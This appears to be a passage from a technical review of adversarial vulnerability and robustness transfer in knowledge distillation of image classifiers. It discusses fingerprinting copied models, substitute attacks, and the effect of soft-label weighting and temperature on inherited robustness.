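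It does vary the weight in an experiment on shape and texture. The teacher, a ResNet50 trained to recognise objects by their shape, went by shape in about 81% of the test cases where shape and texture pointed to different answers. An independent ResNet18 did so in 21%. Distillation on soft labels raised this to 26% with a low weight on the teacher and 50% with a high one. The high weight also lowered the student's accuracy on clean images to 61.5%, close to its teacher's 60.2%. Heavier copying might increase shared vulnerability in the same way. If so, the ImageNet results would understate what a student trained entirely on soft labels inherits.

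The same experiment casts doubt on one of the weights in the table. The paper's appendix lists a soft-label weight of 0.1 for the student described as having a high weight on the teacher, and 0.9 for the student described as having a low one. The results make sense only if these are reversed, so either the numbers or the labels were probably swapped. The entry for VGG19 and ResNet18 has the same combination of 0.9 and 0.1. If the same mistake affected it, most of the weight in that student's loss was on the teacher.

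### Evidence since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a replication of this test, which makes attacks on the teacher and uses an independent student as the baseline. The closest large study used ordinary inputs. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models on images, audio and text. In the core experiments, each combination of dataset and model design had three teachers, and each teacher had ten students per setting. They compared these students with two controls. One was an independently trained network that had the teacher's starting weights but saw the training data in a different order. The other was distilled with an uninformative target that gave every class the same probability.

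Distilled students often resembled their teachers only slightly more than the controls did, and in some settings not at all. The students trained on the useless target frequently made the biggest gains in accuracy, so better accuracy is no proof that anything passed from the teacher. Where there was a clear resemblance, it was lopsided. Mason-Williams and colleagues measured how much distillation increased agreement with the teacher, separately for inputs that the teacher got right and inputs that it got wrong:

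$$\Delta_{\text{correct}} = A_{\text{correct}}(\text{student}) - A_{\text{correct}}(\text{control}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{incorrect}} = A_{\text{incorrect}}(\text{student}) - A_{\text{incorrect}}(\text{control})$$

Here A is the share of inputs on which a network gives the same answer as the teacher. Agreement increased more on the teacher's mistakes, and the imbalance grew with the weight on the teacher. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, because an accurate control already agrees with the teacher on most inputs the teacher gets right, so agreement has more room to rise on the others.

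This bears on adversarial examples because the fooling test uses only images that the attack led the teacher to misjudge. If distillation passes on a teacher's mistakes more readily than the student's overall behaviour suggests, the fooling rate should be higher. The ImageNet results show a similar contrast. Soft labels raised the agreement between VGG19 and its ResNet18 student from 75.6% to 77.2% on ordinary validation images, and from 21.7% to 28.8% on images repainted in unfamiliar styles. The second gain is close to the 6.8-point rise in the fooling rate. The teacher's influence may be easiest to see where independent networks tend to disagree. But Mason-Williams and colleagues did not attack their image classifiers. They use "adversarial transfer" for a different phenomenon, in which a student copies a specific error from a teacher trained on deliberately altered text.

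Parekh, Shukla and Shah (2022) came closer to testing this in *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers*. They computed universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on most images, and reported that these transferred very well from the original networks to distilled versions. They suggested that the distilled networks depend on the original's probabilities. However, there was no independent transformer for comparison, so the result could equally reflect what any two similar transformers share. It is also uncertain whether the original networks were the teachers, since the paper describes the distillation method for this family of transformers as using a convolutional teacher.

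Other researchers have studied the opposite direction, from student to teacher. *Model Mimic Attack* (2024) describes an attack similar to the substitute attack that worked against defensive distillation. It proves that, under certain assumptions, an attacker who trains a student on a network's answers and attacks the student will, after a finite number of rounds, find an adversarial example that also fools the original network. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) reports a variation in which the attacker uses a student trained on several teachers to fool a third party's network. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) uses the share of a student's adversarial examples that also fool its teacher to predict how well robustness will transfer between them.

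These results make it more plausible that distillation aligns the weaknesses of two networks, but they cannot replace the original test. Transfer is not symmetrical. Katzir and Elovici note that earlier researchers found different rates when they swapped the attacked network and the target. An attacker who trains a student specifically to imitate a network may also get a much closer copy than an engineer who wants a small, accurate classifier.

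The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 tests also do not settle whether targeted attacks on a teacher fool its student more than an independent model. Independent networks less often make the same mistake as the attacked network, so a student that repeated its teacher's exact mistake would be more specific evidence of inheritance.

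## How closely do a model's copies share its weaknesses?

Security researchers have measured how often a student repeats its teacher's exact mistakes in order to catch copied models. A customer who buys access to a company's image classifier can send it images, record its answers and train a new network on them, which distills the classifier without the company's consent.

*Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) proposes recognising such copies by the mistakes they share with the original. The owner of a source model prepares a set of altered images, called a fingerprint, tests a suspect model on them and counts how often it gives the same wrong answer as the source. The source is the teacher, and a copy trained from scratch on its answers is a distilled student. An independent model is trained on the same task without access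 to the source.

### Adversarial examples that fool only the source and its copies

Ordinary transferable adversarial examples make poor fingerprints, because they fool independent models too. Lukas and colleagues looked for images that draw one particular wrong answer from the source and its copies but not from independent models. They called these conferrable adversarial examples. Let Transfer be the share of a group of models that assign an image x to the wrong class t. The conferrability score is

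$$\mathrm{Confer}(x,t) = \mathrm{Transfer}(\text{copies}, x, t)\,\times\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{Transfer}(\text{independent}, x, t)\bigr)$$

If 9 out of 10 copies and 2 out of 10 independent models answer t, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. An image scores 0 if every model answers t or if only the source does.

To calculate the score, the owner needs some copies and independent models, and has to train them. For CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues trained 18 copies on images labelled by the source and 18 independent models on the true labels. All of them had the source's design, a 20-layer ResNet. The search for conferrable examples then treats the 36 networks as one. If a(x) is the average output of a group of networks, the combined network computes

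$$E(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(a_{\text{copies}}(x)\,(1 - a_{\text{independent}}(x))\bigr)$$

This gives every class a value that is high when the copies favour the class and the independent models do not. The value has a gradient, unlike a count of wrong answers, so the search can adjust the pixels step by step within the attack radius. The loss has three equally weighted terms, which raise the combined network's highest output, push the source away from its original answer, and keep the copies' average answer close to the source's. For the final fingerprint, the owner keeps only images that score at least 0.95 on the local networks.

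### How well the examples separated copies from independent models

The examples scored almost perfectly on the networks used in the search, but much lower on five new copies and five new independent models. With an attack radius of 0.01 (about 3/255, if pixel values run from 0 to 1), the new copies gave the source's wrong answer 85% of the time and the new independent models 42%, and the mean conferrability score was 0.49. With a radius of 0.15 (about 38/255), the rates rose to 98% and 75%, and the score fell to 0.24. The larger changes were less specific to the source because they raised the rate more for independent models than for copies.

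Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, offer a geometric explanation for this trade-off. Suppose that the smallest change that takes an image across the source's decision boundary has length d, and that the owner stretches it by a factor τ. They derive the condition

$$1 + \frac{2s}{g\,d} \;<\; \tau \;<\; \frac{m}{2L\,d}$$

Here s is the largest difference between a copy's logits and the source's at the altered image, and g is how steeply the source's margin for the wrong class grows at the boundary. The lower limit puts the altered image far enough past the boundary for a copy to make the same mistake. On the right, m is the smallest margin by which independent models favour the correct class on the original image, and L limits how fast their logits can change. The upper limit keeps the altered image close enough to the original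 for independent models to classify it correctly.

For illustration, if d = 0.5, g = 10, s = 1, m = 6 and L = 3, the stretch must be between 1.4 and 2. If a looser copy differs from the source by s = 3, the lower limit rises to 2.2 and no stretch works. Yang and colleagues discard images where this happens. They also estimate the quantities from a limited pool of models and relax the worst cases, so the condition guides the search but does not guarantee the result for every new copy.

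Lukas and colleagues measured a gap of about 30 percentage points between well-trained copies and independent models at a radius of 0.025, or about 6/255. In a test on ten new copies and independent models, every copy matched the source more often than every independent model did. That sample is too small to establish how often the method would mistake an independent model for a copy in practice.

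The independent models still gave the source's wrong answer more than half the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Lukas and colleagues attribute part of this agreement to some classes being similar. If an altered image of a cat fools an independent model at all, the model is likely to call it a dog, as the source does.

They repeated the experiment on 100 classes from ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. This time the local networks included several designs, and the attack radius was 0.15. The table gives the share of the fingerprint on which each network repeated the source's mistake:

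| Network design | Copy | Independent model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 97% | 47% | 50 points |
| ResNet56 | 99% | 50% | 49 points |
| DenseNet | 90% | 47% | 43 points |
| VGG19 | 76% | 34% | 42 points |
| MobileNetV2 | 97% | 61% | 36 points |

The mistakes passed from the source, a ResNet20, to networks of other designs. But all five designs are convolutional, so the experiment does not show whether mistakes would also pass between a transformer and a convolutional network.

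Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, rebuilt the method in different software and also found a gap between copies and independent models. On CIFAR-10, the lowest match rate among the copies was 87%, compared with a highest rate of 28% among the independent models. The gap was smaller on ten classes from ImageNet (46% and 14%) and smaller still on photographs of faces (36% and 21%). The copies started from the source's own weights and trained a little further on its answers, so they had less room to diverge than a student that starts from scratch. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the method than for inheritance through distillation.

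### Which copies lost the source's mistakes?

In Lukas and colleagues' experiments, the owner could still recognise a copy made by fine-tuning the source or removing up to 80% of its weights. This is unsurprising, since such a copy is still mostly the source model. Students trained from scratch are better evidence about distillation, and most of them kept enough of the source's mistakes for the owner to recognise them. They included students with DenseNet and VGG architectures, even though the local networks for CIFAR-10 were all ResNet20s.

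Some copies were trained on the source's answers for images from CINIC, which extends CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs. These copies were about 2 points less accurate than copies trained on CIFAR-10, yet they repeated the source's mistakes more often. Among independent models, those trained on CINIC repeated the source's mistakes less often than those trained on CIFAR-10. Using the same training images therefore seems to explain some of the mistakes that independent models share with a source. The obvious explanation for the additional mistakes that copies share with it is that they learned from its answers.

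Lukas and colleagues trained some copies on true labels for part of the training set and the source's answers for the rest. The match rate fell as the share of true labels grew, though the owner could still recognise copies trained with up to 50% true labels. This is some of the most direct evidence that a student inherits more when it relies more on its teacher. However, the experiment varied the share of images with true labels, whereas a distillation weight combines the true label and the teacher's answer on every image.

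Another copy started from a network already trained on ImageNet32 and then learned CIFAR-10 from the source's answers. It lost the fingerprint, probably because it needed little further training. The starting network passed 80% accuracy after one pass through the data. The same procedure with CINIC images did not remove the fingerprint. A student that begins with useful features may therefore inherit less, though this result came from only one starting network.

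Adversarial training had the largest effect. Copies that used it repeated the source's mistake on only 15% of the fingerprint at a radius of 0.025, far below the rate for ordinary independent models. Adversarial training makes a network resist transferred attacks of every kind, so the low figure does not show that these copies lost only the source's particular weaknesses. An adversarially trained independent model would have been the right comparison. Oddly, the copies' clean accuracy was 89.75%, slightly above the source's 89.30%, although adversarial training usually lowers it.

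### How common are mistakes that only copies share?

Average fooling rates combine mistakes that most similar networks make with mistakes that come from a particular teacher. Conferrable examples separate the two and show that copies share some mistakes specific to their teacher. They are also a stricter test than the ImageNet tests by Ojha and colleagues, because a copy has to give the teacher's wrong answer, not just any wrong answer.

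These images cannot show how common such mistakes are, because the search optimises each one to fool copies but not independent models. A gap of 30 or 50 points therefore applies only to the selected images and is not comparable with the 4 to 17 points that Ojha and colleagues found using ordinary attacks. Lukas and colleagues also tested IPGuard, an earlier fingerprinting method that places images near the source's decision boundary without using any copies. On its images, 17.6% of copies gave the source's wrong answer, compared with 16.3% of independent models. Attacks on the same kind of network can therefore reveal a large inherited weakness or almost none, depending on how the images are chosen.

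Liu and colleagues did the opposite, searching for images that would also fool independent models, as a dishonest owner might do to accuse an innocent competitor. On CIFAR-10, an independent model with a different design and different training images gave the recorded wrong answer 94.3% of the time. Amazon's commercial face-analysis service did so 68.4% of the time. A shared mistake is therefore evidence of copying only if independent models, tested fairly, tend not to make it.

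More recent fingerprinting methods rely even more heavily on selection. *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) places images near the point where all of the source's decision boundaries meet and makes several variants of each. It then tests the images on known copies and known independent models and keeps those that best separate the two groups. This selection is sensible for an owner who needs to catch a thief, but it makes the results even less useful for estimating how much a typical student inherits.

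Unaltered images provide a useful comparison. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, tested a simple fingerprint made of ordinary images that the source gets wrong. If a suspect model makes the same mistakes, it is probably a copy. They compared this with other fingerprints using 100 queries per suspect, and set each method's threshold so that it wrongly accused at most 5% of unrelated models. The table shows the share of copies that each method caught:

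| Images in the fingerprint | Fine-tuned source | Student trained on probabilities | Student trained on the top label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, from IPGuard | 100% | 64% | 12% |
| Adversarial, from a method called ModelDiff | 100% | 59% | 14% |
| Random ordinary images | 100% | 46% | 7% |
| Ordinary images the source gets wrong | 100% | 78% | 46% |

The source's ordinary mistakes identified its students better than these adversarial examples did. This fits the finding of Mason-Williams and colleagues that students agree with their teachers most noticeably on the teachers' errors. Adversarial weaknesses may therefore be only some of the many peculiarities a student inherits from its teacher. But the methods in the table do not search for conferrable examples, and Godinot and colleagues did not retest the method of Lukas and colleagues.

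Every method also detected many more of the students trained on the teacher's full probabilities than of those trained on its top label alone. Full probabilities apparently transmit more of a teacher's peculiarities than top labels do. Godinot and colleagues warn that the benchmarks they used contain many easy cases, so the percentages may be too high.

### Attacks made on the copy and tried on the original

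The substitute attack in *Model Mimic Attack* works in rounds. The attacker queries the teacher for its class probabilities on a few images and trains a student on those images and probabilities. The attacker then uses PGD to find adversarial examples for the student. If one fails to fool the teacher, the attacker adds it to the training set with the teacher's probabilities and trains a new student.

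The paper's proof that one of these examples will eventually transfer depends mainly on an assumption about the student. On every queried image x, the student must pick the same class as the teacher and match every probability closely:

$$\max_k \left|\,p^{\text{student}}_k(x) - p^{\text{teacher}}_k(x)\,\right| < \frac{\varepsilon}{4}$$

Here ε is a tolerance on the probabilities, not the attack radius, which is δ in the paper. The proof also assumes that PGD always finds an adversarial example for the student within δ of the original image, and that the difference between student and teacher changes at a rate of at most β in that region.

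The adversarial examples are all within δ of the same image, so an infinite sequence of them must include some that are arbitrarily close together. Eventually a new example falls within ε/(4β) of an earlier one. The student has already learned the teacher's probabilities at the earlier example to within ε/4. Moving to the new example adds at most another ε/4 to the difference, so the two networks' probabilities there differ by at most ε/2. If ε is less than half the gap between the student's two highest probabilities, both networks must choose the same class, so the student's adversarial example also fools the teacher.

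The proof gives no useful limit on the number of rounds. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so if ε/(4β) were half of δ, more than 10⁹²⁴ examples could fit within distance δ of the image with no two of them close enough for the argument to work. The choice of ε is also a problem. The attacker fixes ε at the start, but it has to be small compared with the student's confidence gap on an adversarial example that PGD will find later. If that example only just crosses the boundary, the gap could be smaller than any ε chosen in advance.

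Ordinary distilled students do not meet the conditions. They usually learn partly from true labels, which pull them away from the teacher's probabilities, and clean-input distillation does not train them on the adversarial examples around an image. A large enough student could probably match its teacher to within a small tolerance on a few hundred queried images, because networks can memorise far more than that. But the paper does not report the difference between its students and their teacher, or an estimate of β, so readers cannot check whether the students in its experiments met the conditions.

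The attacks in those experiments succeeded much faster than the proof would suggest. The teacher was a ResNet50 with 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the attack could change pixel values by up to 0.05, or about 13/255. A small student with three convolutional layers needed an average of 33 queries to the teacher before it produced a successful attack. A ResNet18 student needed 530 and a ResNet34 student needed 4,160, largely because the attacker gave the bigger networks hundreds of starting images. With only five starting images and five adversarial examples per round, the small student never succeeded.

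Additional rounds of imitation barely raised the attack success rate. On CIFAR-10, the average rate stayed between 66% and 70% for the first seventeen rounds, while the number of queried images in the student's training set grew from 10 to 170. It reached 74% and 72% in the last two rounds, but few queries were left for attacks by then. If closer imitation were driving the transfer, the rate should have climbed more clearly. The paper also has no student trained on the same images with true labels, so we can't tell from its success rates how much of the transfer came from copying the teacher.

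*Teach Me to Trick* (2025) includes more baselines, but its target was a third network that had taught nobody. The teachers were a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet, the student was a ResNet-18, and the target was a GoogLeNet, all trained on CIFAR-10. One student switched teachers every four passes through the data, and another learned from both at once. The table shows how often attacks made on each network fooled the GoogLeNet:

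| Network the attack was made on | One-step attack | PGD | Time for 10,000 PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet itself | 88% | 100% | 176 s |
| ResNet-50 teacher | 78% | 93% | 70 s |
| DenseNet teacher | 76% | 91% | 140 s |
| Both teachers together | 77% | 96% | 201 s |
| Student with alternating teachers | 86% | 95% | 33 s |
| Student with joint teachers | 83% | 93% | 32 s |

The students' one-step attacks transferred better than their teachers' did, and their PGD attacks transferred about as well in much less time. The experiment had no ResNet-18 trained without a teacher, so distillation may not be the reason. Small networks may produce attacks that transfer well to GoogLeNet with or without distillation. Giving true labels 30% of the loss instead of none also made little difference to PGD's success. If copying the teacher had a strong effect, that change would probably have made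 a larger difference.

The changes to the images were also large, with a root-mean-square size of about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale. An attack within the usual radius of 8/255 cannot exceed 8 on that measure. Most attacks succeed when the changes are as large as 25, so differences between networks are hard to see. A direct test would be to attack a distilled ResNet-18 and an independent one within the usual radius, then try the resulting images from both on the teacher.

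## Does a robust teacher produce a robust student when distillation uses only clean inputs?

A robust teacher can produce a robust student from clean inputs alone, but the result depends on the teacher and on how much weight the loss gives to matching the teacher's outputs. On CIFAR-10, one student retained 86% of its adversarially trained teacher's robust accuracy, while a student of another such teacher retained only 12%. Giving even a small weight to the true labels removed much of the inherited robustness. The two papers that tested this most directly reached opposite conclusions, probably largely because they weighted the true labels differently.

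### Two experiments with opposite conclusions

In 2019, Goldblum and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and distilled it into two students, using only clean images and setting α to 1. They then attacked each network directly with 20 steps of PGD and an attack radius of 8/255. For comparison, the last two rows of the table show a student of an ordinary teacher and a MobileNetV2 that was adversarially trained without a teacher.

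| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet18 teacher | 76.54% | 44.46% |
| Its ResNet18 student | 76.13% | 40.13% |
| Its MobileNetV2 student | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| MobileNetV2 student of an ordinary ResNet18 | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained MobileNetV2 | 80.50% | 46.90% |

The two MobileNetV2 students had the same design and distillation procedure but different teachers, so the 38-point gap between them is good evidence that robustness passed through the teacher's outputs on clean images. The robust teacher's student also inherited its teacher's lower clean accuracy, scoring about 17 points below the ordinary teacher's student.

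Adversarial training still produced the better MobileNetV2, by about 9 points of robust accuracy and 4 points of clean accuracy. But it took 41 hours on a single graphics card, while clean-input distillation into the same architecture took about 5 hours, not counting the time to train the teacher.

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) concluded in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness. They gave half of the loss to the true labels (α = 0.5). Their CIFAR-10 teacher was a large WideResNet trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalises changes in a network's output when an attacker alters an image. At a radius of 8/255, the teacher's robust accuracy was 56.68% and its MobileNetV2 student's was 5.97%.

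On ImageNet, an adversarially trained ResNet50 teacher kept 59.4% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD at a radius of 0.003 (about 0.8/255). The ResNet18 distilled from it kept 1.5%, and an independent ResNet18 kept 2.0%. The attacks used 1,000 images, so the difference between the two ResNet18s amounts to five images and could easily be chance.

"Fails to preserve" is a fair description of both results, but it doesn't mean that nothing transferred. The CIFAR-10 student was clearly more robust than an independent MobileNetV2 when the attacks were smaller:

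| Attack radius | Robust teacher | Distilled student | Independent student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 84.92% | 92.56% | 91.82% |
| 1/255 | 82.36% | 42.74% | 7.43% |
| 2/255 | 79.35% | 24.63% | 1.11% |
| 4/255 | 72.28% | 12.55% | 0.00% |
| 8/255 | 56.68% | 5.97% | 0.00% |

At an attack radius of 1/255, the distilled student resisted attack on 35 more images in every 100 than the independent student, and it was slightly more accurate on clean images. At 8/255, the usual radius, almost all of the robustness advantage was gone, so testing only at that radius would have missed most of the robustness the student inherited.

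The ImageNet student showed no such advantage. At a radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, it scored 25.7%, against 24.9% for the independent ResNet18. A vision transformer without adversarial training may have been a better teacher, even though its robust accuracy at that radius was lower than the ResNet50's (55.4% against 61.9%). Its ResNet18 student scored 30.1%, about 5 points above the independent network, or about 2.6 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent samples of 1,000 images. The advantage shrank to less than a point at a radius of 0.003.

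### How true labels displace the teacher's robustness

The closest comparison between the papers is on CIFAR-10, where Shao and colleagues and Goldblum and colleagues both distilled a TRADES-trained WideResNet into a MobileNetV2. The two teachers had the same clean accuracy, 84.92%, and almost the same robust accuracy, so they were probably the same publicly released network. Both groups trained their students for 200 passes through the data, starting at the same learning rate and reducing it at the same two points.

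| | Weight on true labels | Student's clean accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues | None | 85.6% | 21.69% |
| Shao and colleagues | Half | 92.56% | 5.97% |

Two differently run experiments can't isolate the effect of α, but a sweep by Goldblum and colleagues comes close. They distilled the adversarially trained ResNet18 into MobileNetV2 six times, changing only the weights:

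| α | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 38.21% | 76.86% |
| 0.99 | 28.36% | 82.93% |
| 0.95 | 9.65% | 91.58% |
| 0.90 | 7.96% | 92.34% |
| 0.70 | 7.54% | 92.33% |
| 0.50 | 2.73% | 92.14% |

When the true labels got 5% of the weight, the student lost three quarters of its robust accuracy and gained almost 15 points of clean accuracy. Lowering α below 0.95 barely changed clean accuracy. Of the TRADES teacher's two students, the one trained with half the weight on true labels also had higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, so α is the most likely reason for most of the gap between them.

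Some algebra shows how much the true labels change what the student learns. At a temperature of 1, the two terms of the distillation loss combine into a single one:

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q^{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,q^{\text{student}}\right) + (1-\alpha)\left(-\log q^{\text{student}}_y\right) = -\sum_i \left[\alpha\, q_i^{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,y_i\right]\log q_i^{\text{student}} + \text{constant}$$

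Here $y_i$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class, and the constant does not depend on the student. The student learns to match the expression in square brackets, which is a weighted average of the teacher's probabilities and the true label.

Suppose a robust teacher gives a training image of a cat a probability of 0.3 for "cat", 0.5 for "dog" and 0.2 for all other classes combined. With α = 1, the student learns to classify the image as a dog. With α = 0.5, its target is 0.65 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog". The true class always receives at least half of the target at α = 0.5, so it ranks highest even when the teacher is wrong. When the teacher is right but unsure, adding the true label makes the target more confident. Shao and colleagues state a temperature of 1 for their ImageNet students, and they probably used it on CIFAR-10 too.

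The exact values of α in the sweep are harder to interpret. Goldblum and colleagues used a temperature of 30, and the loss printed in their paper divides the student's logits by the temperature in both terms but multiplies only the teacher's term by T², or 900. Under this loss, a 1% weight on the true labels would contribute about one part in 89,000 of the student's target. That is hardly enough to lower robust accuracy by 10 points, so their code probably weighted the terms differently from the printed formula. An α of 0.5 may therefore not mean the same thing in the two papers, although the sweep still shows the direction of the effect.

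The groups also disagreed about what counts as normal distillation. Goldblum and colleagues treated matching the teacher alone as its purest form. Shao and colleagues kept the true labels because they considered them a standard part of the method and essential for clean accuracy. They also reported that removing the true-label term from adversarially robust distillation (ARD), which trains students on attacked images, made the students more robust but much less accurate on clean images.

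An engineer who distils a network to get an accurate classifier will usually want to train on the true labels too, so the lower figures are the better guide to everyday practice. The higher figures show how much robustness a teacher's soft labels can pass on when the student trains on them alone.

### Temperature and augmentation

Goldblum and colleagues varied the temperature while keeping the same ResNet18 teacher and MobileNetV2 student architecture. The student's robust accuracy was 35.44% at a temperature of 1 and between 38.21% and 38.65% at 10, 30, 50 and 100. Raising the temperature therefore helped by about 3 points, but the exact value made little difference. The results at the four higher temperatures came from separate training runs, so their closeness also suggests that chance differences between runs were small.

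Temperature may matter more when the loss includes true labels, because it then affects how much the teacher's term influences training relative to the labels. The sweep appears to use α = 1 throughout, so it does not test this.

Data augmentation had a larger effect. During training, engineers often flip images horizontally or crop them at random, which gives the network slightly different versions of each photograph. No attacker is involved, so these still count as clean inputs. The student's results were as follows:

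| Training images | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaugmented | 32.05% | 75.76% |
| Flips only | 35.39% | 76.24% |
| Crops only | 37.31% | 76.31% |
| Flips and crops | 38.21% | 76.86% |
| Adversarial examples made on the teacher | 38.33% | 76.76% |

The teacher was probably a ResNet18, although the original table's caption names a WideResNet. The row for flips and crops matches the ResNet18 teacher's result to two decimal places, while neither WideResNet teacher in the paper gave a MobileNetV2 student more than 21.69% when distillation used only clean images.

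Goldblum and colleagues suggest that augmentation helps because the student sees the teacher's behaviour at more points. The order of the results fits this explanation, although most of the robustness transferred even without augmentation. The last row is not clean-input distillation, because the student trained on attacked images. Those images raised robust accuracy by only 0.12 points over flips and crops, and generating them slowed training considerably.

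These figures help bound how much of the disagreement over the TRADES teacher could come from something other than α. Shao and colleagues' training details mention neither temperature nor augmentation, so suppose they used a temperature of 1 and no augmentation. If both effects were as large with the TRADES teacher as in these figures, and added up, they would explain about 9 of the 16 points between the two students. That is close to a worst case, and it still leaves about 7 points for the true labels to explain.

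Stronger augmentation might carry more robustness. Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *MixACM*, give a theoretical reason to expect this from mixup, a technique that trains a network on weighted averages of two images. For a random weight λ between 0 and 1, the new image is

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j$$

and its label is the same weighted average of the two labels. Let D be the training images with their true labels and D′ the same images with the teacher's answers. Under certain assumptions, Awais and colleagues prove that, for any positive number c,

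$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(D) + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(D') \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}(D) + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}(D')$$

The left side is the student's average loss under the worst change within the attack radius, and the right side is its loss on the mixed images. A student with a low loss on the mixed images therefore also has a low loss under attack, even though it never trained on an attacked image.

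The theorem covers only problems with two classes and requires the student and teacher to have the same structure. It also gives only an upper bound on the loss under attack, and a high bound would guarantee little. The main experiments do not test the idea for ordinary distillation, because every student trained with mixup also matched the teacher's internal features.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found large gains from strong augmentation in *AdvFunMatch*. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one photograph onto another, raised a student's accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.40% to 57.02% on CIFAR-10. But that student also trained on images altered to maximise its disagreement with the teacher, so the gain may not carry over to a student trained only on clean images.

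### Why did some teachers fail without any true labels?

True labels cannot explain every failure, because some robust teachers passed on very little even at α = 1. These are the MobileNetV2 students that Goldblum and colleagues trained on soft labels alone:

| Teacher | Teacher, clean | Student, clean | Teacher, robust | Student, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, adversarial training | 76.54% | 76.86% | 44.46% | 38.21% |
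| WideResNet, TRADES | 84.92% | 85.6% | 56.61% | 21.69% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | 84.41% | 92.49% | 45.75% | 5.46% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training, CIFAR-100 | 59.9% | 25.54% | 28.36% | 1.30% |

The ResNet18 was the least robust of the three CIFAR-10 teachers but produced the most robust student. A teacher's robustness score also doesn't reliably predict its student's robustness when the student is trained on attacked images, according to *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*.

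In the third row, the student learned only from the WideResNet's answers, yet it was 8 points more accurate than the WideResNet on clean test images. The other two CIFAR-10 students were within a point of their teachers. An 8-point improvement would be surprising if the teacher was wrong as often on the training images as on the test images, because the student would have learned those mistakes too.

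One possible explanation is that the teacher had memorised its training images. With about 46 million parameters and 50,000 training images, it may have classified almost all of them correctly and confidently, though it was right on only 84% of new ones. Its soft labels for the training images would then have been close to the true labels, and a student trained on them would have learned almost what an independent student learns, whatever the value of α.

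This is an inference, since the paper reports neither the teacher's accuracy nor its confidence on the training images. But the student does look like one trained on true labels. Its 92.49% clean accuracy and 5.46% robust accuracy are close to the 92.33% and 7.54% the student scored at α = 0.70 in the α sweep. A simple test would be to distil the same teacher on new photographs, which it could not have memorised.

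Memorisation doesn't explain the TRADES teacher's result as easily. Its student was only 0.7 points more accurate than the teacher on clean images, which suggests it copied many of the teacher's mistakes. Yet the student kept only 38% of the teacher's robust accuracy, compared with 86% for the ResNet18's student.

The difference in size may have contributed. The MobileNetV2 has about 2.3 million parameters, a fifth as many as the ResNet18 and a twentieth as many as a WideResNet, so it may have been too small to copy the larger network closely. But size cannot explain the whole result, because the two WideResNets were equally large and one passed on four times as much robust accuracy as the other.

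The student failed differently on CIFAR-100, where it did not learn the task properly even on clean images. Its clean accuracy was 25.54%, less than half of its teacher's, which left little accuracy for an attack to remove. It also kept only about 5% of its clean accuracy under attack, whereas the ResNet18's student on CIFAR-10 kept half. Adding a small weight on the true labels (α = 0.95) raised the student's clean accuracy to 75.94%, 16 points above its teacher's, but its accuracy under attack was 0.02%.

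This leaves the CIFAR-100 evidence ambiguous, because neither student matched the teacher well on clean images without help from the true labels. Goldblum and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the dataset's many similar-looking classes, which make a small change more likely to push an image into the wrong class. They used a temperature of 5 on CIFAR-100 instead of 30 and published no temperature sweep for that dataset, so a poor choice of settings could also explain the difficulty.

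### Does the robustness survive stronger attacks?

The defensive distillation papers reported high resistance to attack for networks whose gradients had vanished. In *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) suspected the same problem in the experiment by Goldblum and colleagues and reran it with α = 1 and a temperature of 30. They distilled two adversarially trained teachers, a VGG11 and a ResNet18, into ResNet50 students on clean CIFAR-10 images.

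They then attacked the students with AutoPGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, using 50 steps and 10 random starting points. The attack could change an image by a total Euclidean distance of up to 1.0, so the scores are not directly comparable with those at 8/255. When they attacked the students at a temperature of 1, as an ordinary test would, the students seemed about as robust as the original paper had reported. When they divided the students' logits by 30 before computing the gradient, robust accuracy fell sharply:

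| Teacher | Teacher, clean | Student, clean | Teacher, robust (PGD) | Student, robust (AutoPGD, logits divided by 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 78.3% | 80.12% | 47.67% | 20.89% |
| ResNet18 | 82.38% | 83.72% | 51.15% | 2.83% |

Vaishnavi and colleagues concluded that vanishing gradients made their students appear robust and that ordinary distillation is not a feasible way to transfer robustness. The first conclusion is convincing for those students, because rescaling the logits changes no predictions and so cannot have created the adversarial examples.

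However, their experiment may have created the problem. They trained both the teachers and the students at a temperature of 30, which probably inflated the logits of both, as in defensive distillation. Goldblum and colleagues mention temperature only for distillation and say they trained their teachers with the usual adversarial methods, so those teachers probably had logits of normal size.

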